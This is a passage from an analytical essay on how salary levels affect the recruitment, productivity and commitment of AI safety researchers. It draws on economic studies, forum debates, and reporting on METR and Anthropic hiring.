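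Some cheap places are also hard to pay people in. BlueDot, for example, can't send money to India, Russia or Belarus.

### How money worries affect the work

Pay below need can also harm the work of people who have already taken the job. AIM says that financial stress worsens their judgement and that they spend time to save money. Larsen wanted higher pay for the second reason.

Suppose an employer pays a researcher $100,000 for 2,000 hours a year, or $50 an hour. To save $300 a month in rent, the researcher moves further out and spends an extra 250 hours a year commuting. If half of those hours come out of work, the employer loses $6,250 of research time to save the researcher $3,600. Raising the salary enough to cover the extra rent would cost the employer less, even after tax. If the hours all come out of the researcher's evenings instead, the employer loses nothing at first, but the researcher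 may get tired and leave sooner.

The best experimental evidence on financial worry comes from *Do Financial Concerns Make Workers Less Productive?* (2024). Kaur, Mullainathan and colleagues hired 408 poor men in rural Odisha, India, for two weeks during the season when farm work is scarce. The men stitched leaves into disposable plates for restaurants. About two-thirds of them had debts, and a similar share would have struggled to find 1,000 rupees, about four days' wages, in an emergency.

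All the men earned the same rate for each plate. The researchers randomly chose some of them to receive what they had earned so far about four days before the last day, while the rest got nearly all their earnings on the last day. The early payment was about as much as the men had typically earned in the previous month. It changed only the date they were paid, so it didn't make them richer.

The men who got money early quickly paid off loans and bought food, clothes and fuel. Starting the next day, they made about 7% more plates than the others. They also seemed to make fewer mistakes, which the researchers measured by counting extra leaves, extra stitches and holes from stitches the men had pulled out. The evidence on mistakes is weaker for the whole group but clearer for the poorer men, whose output also rose more.

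Kaur and colleagues tested whether worry was the cause. They told the men their payment dates a few days in advance, and output didn't change until the money arrived, so gratitude for an early payday is an unlikely explanation. Better nutrition is also unlikely, because the men's breakfasts didn't change. Separately, a higher rate per plate made the men produce more but didn't reduce their mistakes. This suggests that cash helped them concentrate, and didn't just make them try harder.

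Most AI safety researchers are in a very different position. Even a grantee on $50,000 is unlikely to be under pressure from a moneylender, and the effect in India was concentrated among the poorest men. The effect may not hold even for poor people in rich countries. Kaur and colleagues mention an American study by Carvalho, Meier and Wang that found no difference in how well low-income people thought before and after payday. They also cite an estimate that the average American spends 6.4 working hours a week distracted by thoughts about money. Those Americans are much more like researchers, but the estimate is self-reported and can't show how much a raise would help. Distraction might harm difficult research more than it harms plate-making, but the experiment gives no evidence on that, and research output is harder to measure.

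Even if the whole effect carried over, 7% more output would be worth about £3,400 for someone who earns £49,000 and whose work is worth about that much. That is a third of the average raise at AIM, so the extra output would cover the raise by itself only if the person's work were worth about three times their salary. Otherwise, most of the benefit would have to come from hiring better people and keeping them longer.

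The experiment changed when people got their money, not how much they got, so its more direct lesson for funders is about timing. People who live on grants often wait a long time to find out whether they will have an income. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund was so unsure of its own funding that it put on hold about 40% of the grants it would otherwise have made. One applicant emailed twice in four months and got no reply. EA Funds now warns that people who can't get funding in time may have to choose something safer, such as a PhD or a less useful job. A faster decision might relieve as much worry as a larger grant, without raising the researcher's pay.

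## How pay changes the number and ability of candidates

Whether a raise like AIM's attracts better candidates depends on their reservation wages, the lowest salaries they would accept. Suppose five people could do a job well, and their reservation wages are $120,000, $180,000, $260,000, $450,000 and $900,000. An employer that offers $200,000 can hire two of them. At $300,000 it can hire three, and raising the offer to $400,000 adds no one.

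Supply elasticity therefore depends on where pay starts. In this example, raising pay by 50%, from $200,000 to $300,000, also increases the number of candidates by 50%, so the elasticity is 1. Raising pay from $300,000 to $400,000 adds no candidates, so the elasticity is zero.

Whether higher pay attracts better researchers depends on why candidates ask for more. If the $450,000 candidate wants that much because AI companies compete for their research, a high salary gets the employer a strong researcher. If the candidate wants it only because they have a large mortgage, the employer may pay $450,000 for someone no better than the person it could have hired for $180,000.

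### Who a higher offer might reach

In *Considerations on Compensation* (2021), a software engineer who donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, considered the possible recruits. The post responded to Lightcone's announcement that year and assumed an employer with plenty of money.

The easiest people to recruit already agree that the work matters, but hold ordinary jobs and donate part of their income. Some don't know that a safety employer pays close to what they earn now, and publishing salaries is enough to reach them. Others have children or a house near the office, and couldn't cover the costs on a typical nonprofit salary. Some expect to enjoy the work less than their current job, and might accept that or lower pay, but not both.

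Other people could afford to donate but save the money instead. The engineer once did this, mainly from fear of having fewer options if circumstances changed. A pay cut also leaves people with fewer options. That matters little to someone who is certain that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years, but a good deal to someone who is only fairly sure.

The engineer thought the damage to a programmer's career could easily cost more than the pay cut. Suppose a programmer gives up $60,000 a year for four years at a nonprofit, then returns to industry and earns $40,000 a year less than they otherwise would have for the next ten years. The pay cut costs them $240,000 and the weaker career costs $400,000. To make up for both, the nonprofit would have to raise the salary by $160,000 a year, though the gap in salaries is only $60,000.

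The post made an exception for organisations that do large-scale machine learning research, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because experience there looks good to later employers. The exception probably covers many safety researchers in 2026, since AI companies now advertise for people who know AI safety. It is less likely to cover programmers who maintain a nonprofit's website.

The engineer didn't expect more money to attract anyone who knows the arguments for working on AI risk and finds them unconvincing. This seems too strong. People often take jobs at companies whose goals they don't care about, and a sceptic might take a job testing AI models because the work is interesting and the salary is good. Whether an employer should want such people depends on how much commitment affects their work.

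In 2021, most programmers had never heard of effective altruism, but they knew which technology companies paid best. The engineer argued that a nonprofit matching those companies' pay would be news on technology forums, and that some readers who noticed the salary would become interested in the mission. If experienced people are scarce, high pay could bring in more of them than competing for the few who are already convinced.

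METR got publicity of this kind in August 2026, when Business Insider interviewed its founder, Beth Barnes, about the shortage of safety researchers. 金融界 covered the story for Chinese readers in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), under a headline about failing to find people at $500,000 a year. There is no public record of how many people applied as a result. Some applicants who come for the money will be unsuitable, and the engineer warned that some would pretend to share the employer's goals. If a headline brings in 600 more applications and each takes half an hour to read, reading them all takes 300 hours, or nearly two months of full-time work. The engineer still preferred having too many applicants to having too few.

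High salaries also attract hostile headlines. The engineer wasn't very worried about this, because most readers would react to a nonprofit paying engineers $300,000 much as they would to one paying $500,000. Donors who fund work on long-term risks probably wouldn't mind, although some future donors and employees who were new to these ideas might. The engineer thought anyone who expects human-level AI to take more than 30 years should consider this risk.

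A recent example suggests that high pay mostly gives existing critics another thing to criticize, rather than creating new critics. Ottenheimer (2026), in *METR DFIR Role*, mocked METR's advertisement for a job in cyberforensics, the investigation of computer break-ins, at $402,048 to $578,583, but made only a passing joke about the salary. Ottenheimer's main objections, which a lower salary would not have answered, were that METR had relied too heavily on OpenAI while investigating an incident involving OpenAI's models, and that it had taken three weeks to notice a theft of about $600,000 in computing credits.

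### Why concern about AI does not close the gap

People who think AI might kill them have a selfish reason to work on safety, which might seem to make up for lower pay. In 2023 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated how much this reason is worth in dollars.

The estimate uses the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. The writer put it at $6.5 million, the middle of a range from $5 million to $8 million. The writer then supposed that a researcher has a 5% chance of making a difference, and that the difference would be to lower everyone's risk of death from AI by five percentage points, say from 20% to 15%. The researcher's own safety benefit is then

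5% × 5% × $6.5 million = $16,250.

AI researchers earn more than most people and can spend more on safety, so they may value their lives more highly. If they value them five times as highly, the benefit is $81,250.

The writer compared this with the income a PhD student gives up. A student on a $35,000 stipend who could earn $123,000 as a junior software engineer loses $88,000 a year, or $440,000 over five years. The safety benefit offsets 4% of the loss at the lower valuation and 18% at the higher one.

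Even these figures overstate the personal benefit to a researcher. A 5% chance of lowering the risk by five percentage points is an expected reduction of a quarter of a point, so 80 such researchers would remove the whole 20% risk. More than 80 people already do this work, and few of them would say the problem is nearly solved. If a typical researcher achieves a hundredth as much, the personal benefit is between about $160 and $800.

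The benefit is much larger if the researcher also cares about other people. The writer imagined someone who cares about 150 friends and acquaintances a tenth as much as about themselves. Those people's safety adds 15 times the researcher's own benefit, which brings the total to $260,000 on the lower valuation and $1.3 million on the higher one. The higher total is well above the $440,000 of lost income. But if the researcher again achieves only a hundredth as much, it falls to $13,000, and concern for friends and acquaintances no longer justifies giving up the income.

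The result reverses only for someone who also cares about strangers. The writer calculated that a person who valued all 8 billion lives as highly as their own would put the benefit at $400 trillion. Few people choose jobs that way, and those who come closest may already work in the field. To hire anyone else, an employer has to offer something else, and money is the obvious choice.

METR's candidates, unlike the student, mainly give up equity. An engineer who turns down $200,000 a year in shares loses $1 million over five years, more than twice the student's loss.

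### What one more hire costs

An employer that raises its offer to attract new people usually has to raise the pay of its existing staff too, or explain why a newcomer earns more for the same work. Suppose an employer has 35 staff, each on $400,000, and could hire two more people if it paid $450,000. The raises for existing staff would cost 35 × $50,000 = $1.75 million a year, and the two new salaries would cost $900,000. The employer would spend an extra $2.65 million a year, or $1.325 million for each new person on a $450,000 salary.

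In general,

cost per extra hire = new salary + (raise × current staff) ÷ number of extra hires.

In the example, pay rises by 12.5% and staff by 5.7%, so the elasticity is about 0.46. If hires rise in proportion to the number of suitable candidates, the same $50,000 raise has these results at other elasticities:

| Supply elasticity | Extra hires | Cost per extra hire |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.1 | $2.05 million |
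| 0.5 | 2.2 | $1.25 million |
| 1 | 4.4 | $850,000 |
| 2 | 8.8 | $650,000 |
| 4 | 17.5 | $550,000 |

As elasticity rises, the cost per hire falls quickly at first and then levels off, because the new person's salary makes up a growing share of it. An employer therefore gains much more from finding out whether its elasticity is 0.25 or 1 than whether it is 2 or 4.

This calculation leaves out people who would have quit without the raise. If one of the 35 would have left, the employer has 37 people at $450,000 instead of 34 at $400,000. It pays $3.05 million more for three extra people, or about $1.02 million each.

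It could also pay only the newcomers more, which would cut the cost to $450,000 per newcomer for as long as the other 35 accepted the difference. Lightcone similarly bases each salary on that person's market rate. METR's broad pay ranges also allow it to pay one person much more than another.

### Evidence from other scientists

Nobody has published an estimate of how much the supply of AI safety researchers responds to pay. Some of the best evidence on young scientists comes from the Graduate Research Fellowship, a prestigious US government award that pays graduate students in science and engineering a stipend. Freeman, Chang and Chiang (2005), in *Supporting "The Best and Brightest" in Science and Engineering*, used records of more than 200,000 applicants from 1952 to 2004. The stipend's value relative to what graduates could earn in a job varied widely over those years, so they could see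 how applications changed with it.

A 10% increase in the stipend raised applications by an estimated 8% to 10% (an elasticity of 0.8 to 1), after adjusting for the number of science graduates and the number of recent awards.

Winners also scored higher on measures of academic skill when the stipend was worth more. Their average skills fell when the government gave more awards, but Freeman and colleagues concluded that there were enough qualified applicants to give many more awards without much loss of quality. They also thought higher stipends could attract some outstanding students who would otherwise choose other careers.

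A larger pool of applicants improves quality only a little if the new applicants are, on average, as able as the existing ones. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which runs the programme, now gets nearly 14,000 applications a year and makes about 2,000 awards. Suppose a higher stipend brings in 10% more applicants of the same average quality, their abilities follow a bell curve, and the judges always pick the best 2,000. The winners' average ability then rises by about 0.05 standard deviations, which would be less than one point on an IQ scale. For a larger improvement, the new applicants would have to be better than the existing ones, as they might be if the best students have the best alternatives.

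The fellowship result probably overstates what an AI safety employer would gain by raising pay. Applying for a fellowship takes far less commitment than leaving a job, and many applicants would have gone to graduate school anyway. A 10% raise also costs only $3,500 on a $35,000 stipend but $40,000 on a $400,000 salary, and someone who already earns $400,000 may not change jobs for 10% more. The study is a better guide to stipends for fellowships like MATS, which also recruit people early in their careers.

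Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, looked at the whole American research workforce and reached a less encouraging result. Most R&D spending goes to salaries, and the number of scientists rises little when pay rises. Goolsbee therefore argued that when the government spends more on research, a significant part of the money goes to higher pay for scientists who would have been doing research anyway.

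Goolsbee tested this with wages from the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey, and found that government research spending raised scientists' wages significantly, especially in occupations close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, didn't get the same increases, according to *rerouting the pork barrel*, an article that used the study to criticise a plan for more research funding. This makes it less likely that wages rose simply because all engineers were doing well.

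Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how much research government spending produces may be 30% to 50% too high. If an analyst credits a programme with 150 extra projects and the estimate is 50% too high, the programme produced 100. Across that range, most of the apparent gain was extra research, but about a quarter to a third of it was higher pay. Companies without government money also had to pay their scientists more, so public funding displaced some private research.

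The two studies are compatible, because a single programme can attract applicants from elsewhere within months, while a country needs years to train many more physicists or bring them from abroad. AI safety is somewhere in between. It employs a small fraction of the people who can do machine learning, so it has far more people to draw on than the government did when it wanted more physicists. But only a few people have led safety research projects for several years, and if several funders try to hire them at once, most of the money may go into higher salaries for them.

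A raise can help one employer a lot but do little for the field. If METR hires someone from another safety nonprofit, the number of researchers in the field stays the same. In one online discussion, someone involved in METR's hiring said that only two or three of its employees had held full-time technical safety jobs before joining, and that METR tried not to take people away from other good work. Another participant disagreed, saying they recognised about half the names on METR's staff list as people who had been around AI safety for four to eight years. Both could be right, since many people spend years on part-time projects or looking for work before they get a full-time job in the field.

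### Why METR can't find enough people

In the August 2026 interview, as 金融界 reported it, Barnes said that METR would ideally be many times larger, and that it could raise the money for this but couldn't find the people. It had 35 staff and was offering candidates up to $503,000. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage already limited the questions METR could study, especially about how AI models reason internally.

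This doesn't show that higher pay would fail, because for many candidates an AI company's shares may be worth more than the salary. In the week in September when Ottenheimer wrote about it, the maximum salary for METR's cyberforensics job was about $75,000 higher than the maximum given in the interview. Poor benefits are an unlikely explanation, since METR pays for relocation, gives 21 weeks of parental leave and matches employees' pension contributions up to 8% of salary.

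Some evidence suggests that very high salaries don't attract everyone. In a discussion a few months after *Considerations on Compensation*, one participant said that leading researchers had, in a few cases, been offered more than $500,000 a year to work on AI safety, and that academics in computer science and machine learning often turned these offers down, having already refused similar ones from companies. These academics either would need even higher pay to move or have reasons for staying that money doesn't affect. But by refusing industry jobs they had already shown that they care less about money than most people, so their choices are weak evidence about engineers at OpenAI.

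A second possibility is that too few people have the skills, in which case raising pay would mostly move the same people between employers. But many people with relevant skills already work at AI companies, and in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of the leading ones signed an open letter warning that AI might be developing faster than people can control it. If 2% of them moved to METR, it would grow by about three-quarters. Not all of them do technical work, and some already do safety research where they are, but the letter strongly suggests that some suitable people exist. Chris Painter, METR's president, thought that more company employees might join if governments set up a clear system of regulation, even without shares, which would mean that pay isn't the only thing keeping them away.

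Training might be too slow, even if plenty of people could learn. The same participants discussed MIRI, which needed researchers who could choose their own problems in a field with few established methods. One of them believed that MIRI had tried training mathematics and computer science students for between six months and two years, and that most still needed too much help from experienced researchers to be worth it. In that situation, higher pay brings in more beginners but no more experienced people to teach them. Much of today's safety research is experimental and probably easier to learn, so MIRI's experience may be a poor guide to METR's.

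An employer could tell these explanations apart by recording where it loses candidates. If people pass its tests and then take a better-paid job, the offer is too low. If hundreds apply and almost all fail the tests, pay is unlikely to be the main problem, unless the strongest people never applied because of the salary. If many who fail do well after a few months of teaching, training is the bottleneck. METR hasn't published these figures.

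Employers might also be looking in too few places. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) tested this by searching for researchers in IT consultancies, which hire out their engineers to other businesses. Coefficient Giving funded their study, *How much technical talent is there?*

They screened 2,121 organisations and kept 403 that offered machine learning services and had a combined 3.27 million or so employees. They wanted people who could build and train a language model from scratch, turn a written method into working code and work out why training had gone wrong. Two reviewers rated 585 LinkedIn profiles by hand, and the team used those ratings to calibrate keyword searches and three AI models, which then assessed employees at the consultancies. For the largest firms, the team had only keyword counts. The central estimate was 1,121 suitable people, with an 80% confidence interval of 252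 to 3,165.

That is about one employee in 2,900, which makes errors a serious problem. On the hand-rated profiles, the combined method found 79% of the experts and wrongly accepted about 7% of everyone else. At that rate, it would wrongly accept about 240,000 of the consultancies' employees. The team corrected for this by assuming how common experts are, from 10% of staff at the smallest firms to 0.1% at the largest, and the total depends heavily on those assumptions. The method can also miss people. At Anthropic, where it had to rely on keywords, it estimated only 9 researchers among 2,000 employees.

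The practical test is more convincing. Schons and colleagues approached 97 companies, more than half of them from outside the 403, about a two-month safety project. Twenty applied and eight completed a paid three-day trial. Each company had to use the equivalent of two full-time engineers to extend an existing codebase with a method for making a language model forget selected knowledge. Three companies scored above 90%, two earned a conditional recommendation and three did too badly to get one. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, two leading AI models in mid-2025, scored 30% to 40%. Models have improved a lot since then, so an employer that is short of engineers should try the task on current models too.

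The consultancies charged between $45 and $350 an hour, apart from two that did the trial for free. At 2,000 hours a year, that comes to $90,000 to $700,000 per person, including the consultancy's costs and profit. At the lower end, the employer pays far less than METR's minimum salary and doesn't have to raise anybody else's pay.

So safety employers rarely consider some capable engineers, and could find some of them with a wider search, without a general raise. A wider search would help less with the shortage of people who can decide what to study. Even the highly competent consultancies preferred to have a senior safety researcher from outside set the goals and direct the research. METR could hire such a firm to run its experiments, but one of METR's 35 people would have to make time to direct the work.

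## How pay changes the commitment of the people hired

The engineers METR could hire through an IT consultancy might do excellent work without caring whether AI is dangerous. Commitment to the mission may matter much more for the people who decide what to study, and some people in the field argue that employers can protect it by paying less.

The argument for lower salaries is that they filter for commitment. Committed people accept less money because they also value what the work achieves, while people who don't care about the mission hold out for the market rate. On this view, employers need the filter because outsiders find it hard to judge whether safety research is any good.

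Suppose two researchers could each earn $400,000 a year at a company. One would give up as much as $150,000 of that to work on safety, and the other would give up nothing. If a nonprofit offers $300,000, only the committed one accepts. If it offers $400,000, both accept, and it can't tell them apart.

This works well because both researchers have the same outside offer. Someone whose best other offer is $280,000 would take the $300,000 job even if they didn't care about safety, and someone with a $600,000 offer who was willing to give up $250,000 would still turn it down. A percentage discount like Lightcone's is a better filter for commitment than a flat low salary, because everyone below the cap gives up the same share of their market pay.

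People also accept low pay for reasons unrelated to the mission. In one forum discussion, someone compared effective altruism jobs with entry-level journalism and work for members of the US Congress, which pay so little that they attract people who have family money or want access to power. A year at a safety nonprofit could likewise help someone get a job at an AI company. Low pay also selects for people who can afford to accept it, as AIM found.

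### Why commitment matters more in safety research

A programmer who doesn't care about a company's product still has to write code that works. Safety research is harder to check, because some of the failures it is meant to prevent will appear only in systems nobody has built yet. A training method might work on today's models but fail on more capable ones, or it might teach models to behave well only during tests. A good paper shows that the researcher is competent, but not necessarily that the work made anyone safer.

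Researchers also make many choices that a manager can't easily check. They can pick a question because it is interesting, easy to publish or attractive to a future employer. Someone who cares about the outcome is more likely to notice that a project has stopped being useful and to say so.

The premise is weaker for jobs where the employer can easily check or specify the work. For example, an employer can tell whether a cloud engineer's servers work, and can give a tester a list of experiments to run.

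In one online exchange, a participant joked that hiring safety researchers is itself an alignment problem, because salaries above $250,000 give highly capable people an incentive to build AI that could be dangerous. The participant argued that an offer of $100,000 moves only those who already care enough to give up $150,000 a year, and thought matching the $250,000 would be worthwhile even if it only kept capable people away from that work.

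Someone else replied that too many other people could take their place for this to make much difference. This person thought a high salary doesn't change what researchers want and "simply hides the problem of their misalignment", while a low salary at least makes the problem obvious, because people who would rather do something else leave. This person was happy for someone who would work for $100,000 to receive $250,000. But an employer can't identify such people by asking, since anyone who wants $250,000 can say they would have worked for less.

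A raise doesn't change a person's aims, but we also can't tell much about those aims from a low salary. The critic of high pay accepted intellectual curiosity as a good enough motive if it led people to solve the problem. But a curious researcher paid $100,000 may be just as tempted as a well-paid one to study something fascinating but useless.

### The dispute over moderate and substantial pay

In 2022 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued for moderate salaries. The writer was worried about organisations that regularly paid more than $150,000, or more than 120% of the market rate, but didn't want anyone to struggle and didn't object to salaries of around $80,000.

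The writer feared that people who care less about the mission would gradually come to run the organisations. People tend to hire others like themselves, so a less committed operations manager may recruit similar colleagues until they are the majority. Even a few such people can harm a small organisation. The writer had seen two less committed employees disrupt the work of ten people so badly that some of the best performers nearly left.

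High pay might put off some of the most committed candidates. They may assume that somebody good will take a well-paid job anyway, and look for work where they would make more difference. This is less of a concern for an employer like METR, whose shortage of candidates is public knowledge.

The writer suggested paying up to 80% of the market rate, with the percentage falling as market pay rises. A person who could earn $200,000 might get 60%, or $120,000. The writer made an exception for people who expect very powerful AI soon or think the risk of extinction is extremely high. For them, getting the work done faster might be worth accepting less commitment. Many AI safety researchers hold one of those views, so the exception may cover much of the field.

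A researcher who replied thought the writer had confused commitment with willingness to accept low pay. Many highly committed people won't work for a low salary, and many people from the wider charity world who accept one don't share effective altruism's concern for what works best. The researcher cited a general-population study, led by Lucius Caviola, that measured how willing people were to give resources to others, including distant strangers, and how much they cared about choosing the most effective way to help. The correlation between the two was only about 0.24.

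If both traits follow a bell curve and an employer hired only from the more generous half of the population, about 58% of its hires would also be in the half that cares more about effectiveness. That is a small improvement on the 50% it would get if it ignored generosity.

Another commenter warned against relying on this number. A correlation of 0.24 is fairly large by the standards of personality research, and a similar measure of generosity gave 0.39, which would raise the 58% to about 63%. The study's questions had also been chosen partly because they predicted interest in effective altruism, which could push the correlation up or down. And willingness to work for less isn't quite the same as willingness to give. The writer who wanted moderate pay still moved towards the researcher's view and agreed that a low salary doesn't select for concern about effectiveness.

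A third commenter pointed out that people can learn to talk like committed effective altruists, and that this gets easier as more material appears online. Accepting a pay cut is harder to fake, so it could be useful as additional evidence of commitment, even if it is weak. This seems right, but the evidence has to be useful enough to justify losing good candidates who turn the job down.

The researcher later wrote a series of posts arguing that effective altruists respond to money much as other people do, so the benefits of substantial pay probably outweigh the cost. The researcher also recommended paying extra for the jobs that do the most good, to draw people into them, but admitted having no hard data and called for someone to collect it.

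One reader, who ran a small organisation, found it odd that the most capable altruists would need large salaries to do good. This reader would doubt how serious someone was about helping people if they demanded $150,000 and would otherwise walk away. Another reader, who was trying to do as much good as possible, gave several reasons to turn down a job that paid far less than that. This reader said that money buys time and security, that people find it insulting to be offered 15% of what they could earn elsewhere, and that very low pay can be a sign that the organisation confuses sacrifice with results.

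They also disagreed about whether a job's value to the world should affect its salary. If a researcher's work is worth $5 million a year, a $50,000 raise pays for itself if it improves the work by 1%. The head of the small organisation replied that an employer can spend only its budget, however valuable the work is. The series author answered that funders set those budgets and should consider the value of the work when they do.

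An earlier forum post argued that an organisation is short of talent only if it offers competitive pay and still can't hire the people it needs. Otherwise it may just be paying too little. In a 2017 survey of the movement's leaders, one respondent dismissed higher salaries as a solution because the most suitable candidates were also the most altruistic.

Against this, the post cited Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had found that some people need substantially more pay than others "even when they buy heavily into the mission". They may be at a different career stage, for example.

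Low pay is especially likely to put off experienced people, who tend to have better offers and larger household bills. The author also expected them to care less than younger people about status or being part of a close-knit group. An employer that relies on low pay may therefore end up with committed people in their twenties and nobody to train them. One commenter added that low salaries may select for poor performers as well as dedicated people, since poor performers have fewer alternatives.

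### A model of motivated workers

The economics paper *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models the value of commitment in organisations such as charities and government departments, whose staff often believe in the mission.

In the model, a worker's effort determines how likely a project is to succeed. The employer can see whether the project succeeded but not how hard the worker tried, so it pays a basic wage plus a bonus for success. Workers who share the employer's mission also value success for its own sake.

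Let V be what success is worth to the employer, b the bonus and m the value the worker personally places on success. Suppose that raising the chance of success to p costs the worker effort worth (c ÷ 2) × p², so that each further improvement is harder than the last. The worker then chooses

p = (b + m) ÷ c.

Money and mission both motivate the worker, and a dollar of either has the same effect. The employer chooses the bonus that maximises p × (V − b), which is

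b = (V − m) ÷ 2, or zero if m is larger than V.

The table uses invented values, with V at $80,000 and c at $100,000. It assumes the basic wage is high enough for the person to take the job.

| Value the worker places on success | Best bonus | Chance of success | Chance of success with no bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $40,000 | 40% | 0% |
| $40,000 | $20,000 | 60% | 40% |
| $80,000 | $0 | 80% | 80% |

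The main result is that employers and workers who share a mission get more done with smaller bonuses. When employers compete for staff, each benefits from attracting workers who share its mission.

The last column is the most relevant to safety research. An employer that can't recognise success can't pay a bonus for it, so the worker's effort depends entirely on how much they care about the work. In practice, people with no commitment still do some work, because managers can check part of it. This supports the premise that commitment matters more when results are hard to judge.

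The model doesn't imply that the basic wage should be low. Workers in it care as much about the mission on a high wage as on a low one, so cutting the wage improves effort only if it changes who takes the job. The model also concerns agreement with a specific mission rather than general generosity. Someone willing to work for very little because they want to help people might have no interest in studying how AI models deceive their users.

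Besley and Ghatak found that hiring people who believe in a mission can also entrench conservatism and make an organisation resist innovation. A safety group that hired people for their devotion to interpretability, for example, might struggle to drop it if another approach proved more promising.

### Three recruitment experiments

Economists have tested whether higher pay attracts less committed people by offering different job terms in different places within Mexico, Zambia and Uganda. All three experiments involved local public service jobs that paid a tiny fraction of what a machine learning engineer earns, so they are better evidence about how this selection works than about how large its effect would be in AI safety.

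*Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) reports on the Mexican experiment, which varied the salary itself. In 2011 the government set out to hire 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest and most violent districts, where they would find out which public services were lacking and report back to the federal government. Recruiters offered 5,000 pesos a month (about $500 at the time) in 65 randomly chosen places and 3,750 pesos in 41 others.

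In total, 2,254 people took a three-hour exam. It included a short intelligence test, a personality questionnaire and 40 agree-or-disagree statements about politics, compassion, self-sacrifice and public service.

The better-paid places attracted about 23 applicants each, compared with 18 elsewhere, although that difference could be due to chance. Their applicants had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs, scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the intelligence test, and were more conscientious and emotionally stable. There was no clear difference on two measures of integrity.

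Applicants in the places offered the higher salary scored higher on the overall measure of public service motivation, and in particular on compassion and belief in social justice.

According to Dal Bó and colleagues, if ability and commitment are unrelated, higher pay attracts abler people who are, on average, less committed. But if abler people also tend to be more committed, higher pay can improve both. Suppose Ana could earn $100,000 elsewhere and would give up $10,000 of it for the mission, while Ben could earn $200,000 and would give up $60,000. A salary of $90,000 would attract only Ana, but $140,000 would also attract Ben, who is more committed.

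This works only if market pay rises faster than the amount people will give up. If Ben would give up $120,000, he would take the job at $90,000 too. Nobody has measured how ability and commitment are related among people who could do AI safety research.

The government then made job offers to randomly chosen applicants who had passed the intelligence test. An offer was 35% more likely to lead to a hire at the higher salary, partly because recruiters could more easily reach those applicants again. Combined with the larger number of applicants, this gives a supply elasticity of about 2. One participant in the effective altruism debate had guessed that doubling salaries in effective altruism would enlarge the talent pool by only about 10%, because the most committed people aren't especially motivated by money. The Mexican result shows that such a guess could be very wrong, though it is no reason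 to expect an elasticity of 2 in AI safety.

The study relied on what applicants said about themselves, and people have more reason to exaggerate their public spirit when a job pays better. The researchers looked for signs of exaggeration and found none. But the experiment compared only applicants and hiring rates, so it couldn't show who did the job better.

The Zambian experiment followed people into the job. Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera and colleagues worked with the government as it recruited for a new community health post. Posters in some districts emphasised career prospects in the health service, while posters in others emphasised helping the community. The job and the pay were the same, so the experiment tested the effect of appealing to ambition rather than the effect of salary.

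The career posters did attract applicants who were less public-spirited on average, but only among the weaker candidates. The stronger ones, whom the government hired, were as public-spirited as those who had answered the community posters, and more talented. They made about 29% more household visits. In their districts, more people used the local clinics, and child malnutrition fell by about 25% compared with the other districts.

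The result shows why it matters whether we look at applicants or at the people hired. The forum writer who argued for moderate pay imagined an employer choosing the median applicant from each group. But a safety nonprofit that hires one applicant in 100 can attract many people with the wrong motives without harm, as long as it rejects them.

In Uganda, Erika Deserranno studied a charity's recruitment of village health promoters, a job that was new to the area. The experiment varied how much applicants expected to earn. Higher expected earnings attracted more applicants and made the posts easier to fill. But people also thought the better-paid job would do less good for the community and, as critics of high pay fear, those who cared most about helping others were less likely to apply. These people tended to stay longer and perform better.

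Part of the disagreement may come from the level of pay. In Mexico the average applicant had earned 4,276 pesos a month in their last job, so the lower salary meant a pay cut for many people and the higher one didn't. Raising pay to what people normally earn allows people to apply who are committed but can't afford a pay cut. Raising it further would probably do less to attract them and more to attract everyone else. If so, the case for higher pay is stronger at a nonprofit that offers $80,000 than at one that offers $400,000.

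The effect of pay also depends on what candidates already know about the job. The Ugandan villagers had never seen this job before and used the pay as a clue to what it was. In Mexico, people read a description of the job and registered their interest before an operator told them the salary. A well-known employer like METR can probably advertise $500,000 without making candidates doubt its purpose, since they can read its research. A new group that offers the same salary before it has published anything might look like another AI startup.

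The Zambian result may also depend on how easily supervisors could see good work. They can count household visits, so a health worker who wants a promotion has a reason to make more of them. An ambitious safety researcher may instead write more papers, whether or not they reduce the risk from AI. The result is therefore a better guide to hiring engineers, whose work a manager can check, than to hiring people who set the research agenda.

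### Anthropic's recruits

Anthropic, the richest employer of safety researchers, reportedly has the same worry. *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (Axios, August 2026) cites a source who said that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, was concerned that new recruits were coming for the money rather than the mission. The reported concern was about recruits in general, not only safety researchers. At the time, some researchers were trying to get shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies went public.

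Amodei's concern is what the selection argument predicts. When Anthropic was small and its shares might have become worthless, joining was a gamble, and belief in the mission was a good reason to take it. By 2026 someone with no interest in safety had an obvious reason to apply. Many people found his concern funny. The Next Web collected some of the jokes, including "Local man discovers economy", and the engineer Gergely Orosz pointed out that Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other AI company.

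The stock market listing in November 2026 showed how large that reason was. According to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned* (Fore, 2026), the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the initial share price. An estimated 598 of the 5,300 employees, not counting the founders, held at least $100 million.

These figures also cast doubt on an earlier sign of commitment. A year before the Axios report, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million* (Burleigh, 2025) reported that many staff had turned down huge offers from Meta, and that Anthropic hadn't matched them. Many may have stayed because they believed in the company, but for anyone whose shares later passed $100 million, staying may also have been the better financial decision. An employer can judge someone's commitment from a refused offer only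 if it knows what they expected to gain by refusing.

A nonprofit can learn something about a researcher's commitment without offering a low salary. A researcher who could join Anthropic but chooses METR may be giving up shares worth millions of dollars. That is a much larger sacrifice than a 30% pay cut, so METR would learn little more about their commitment by also paying them a low salary. Choosing METR doesn't show the same commitment in candidates whom no AI company would hire.

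### Other ways to test commitment

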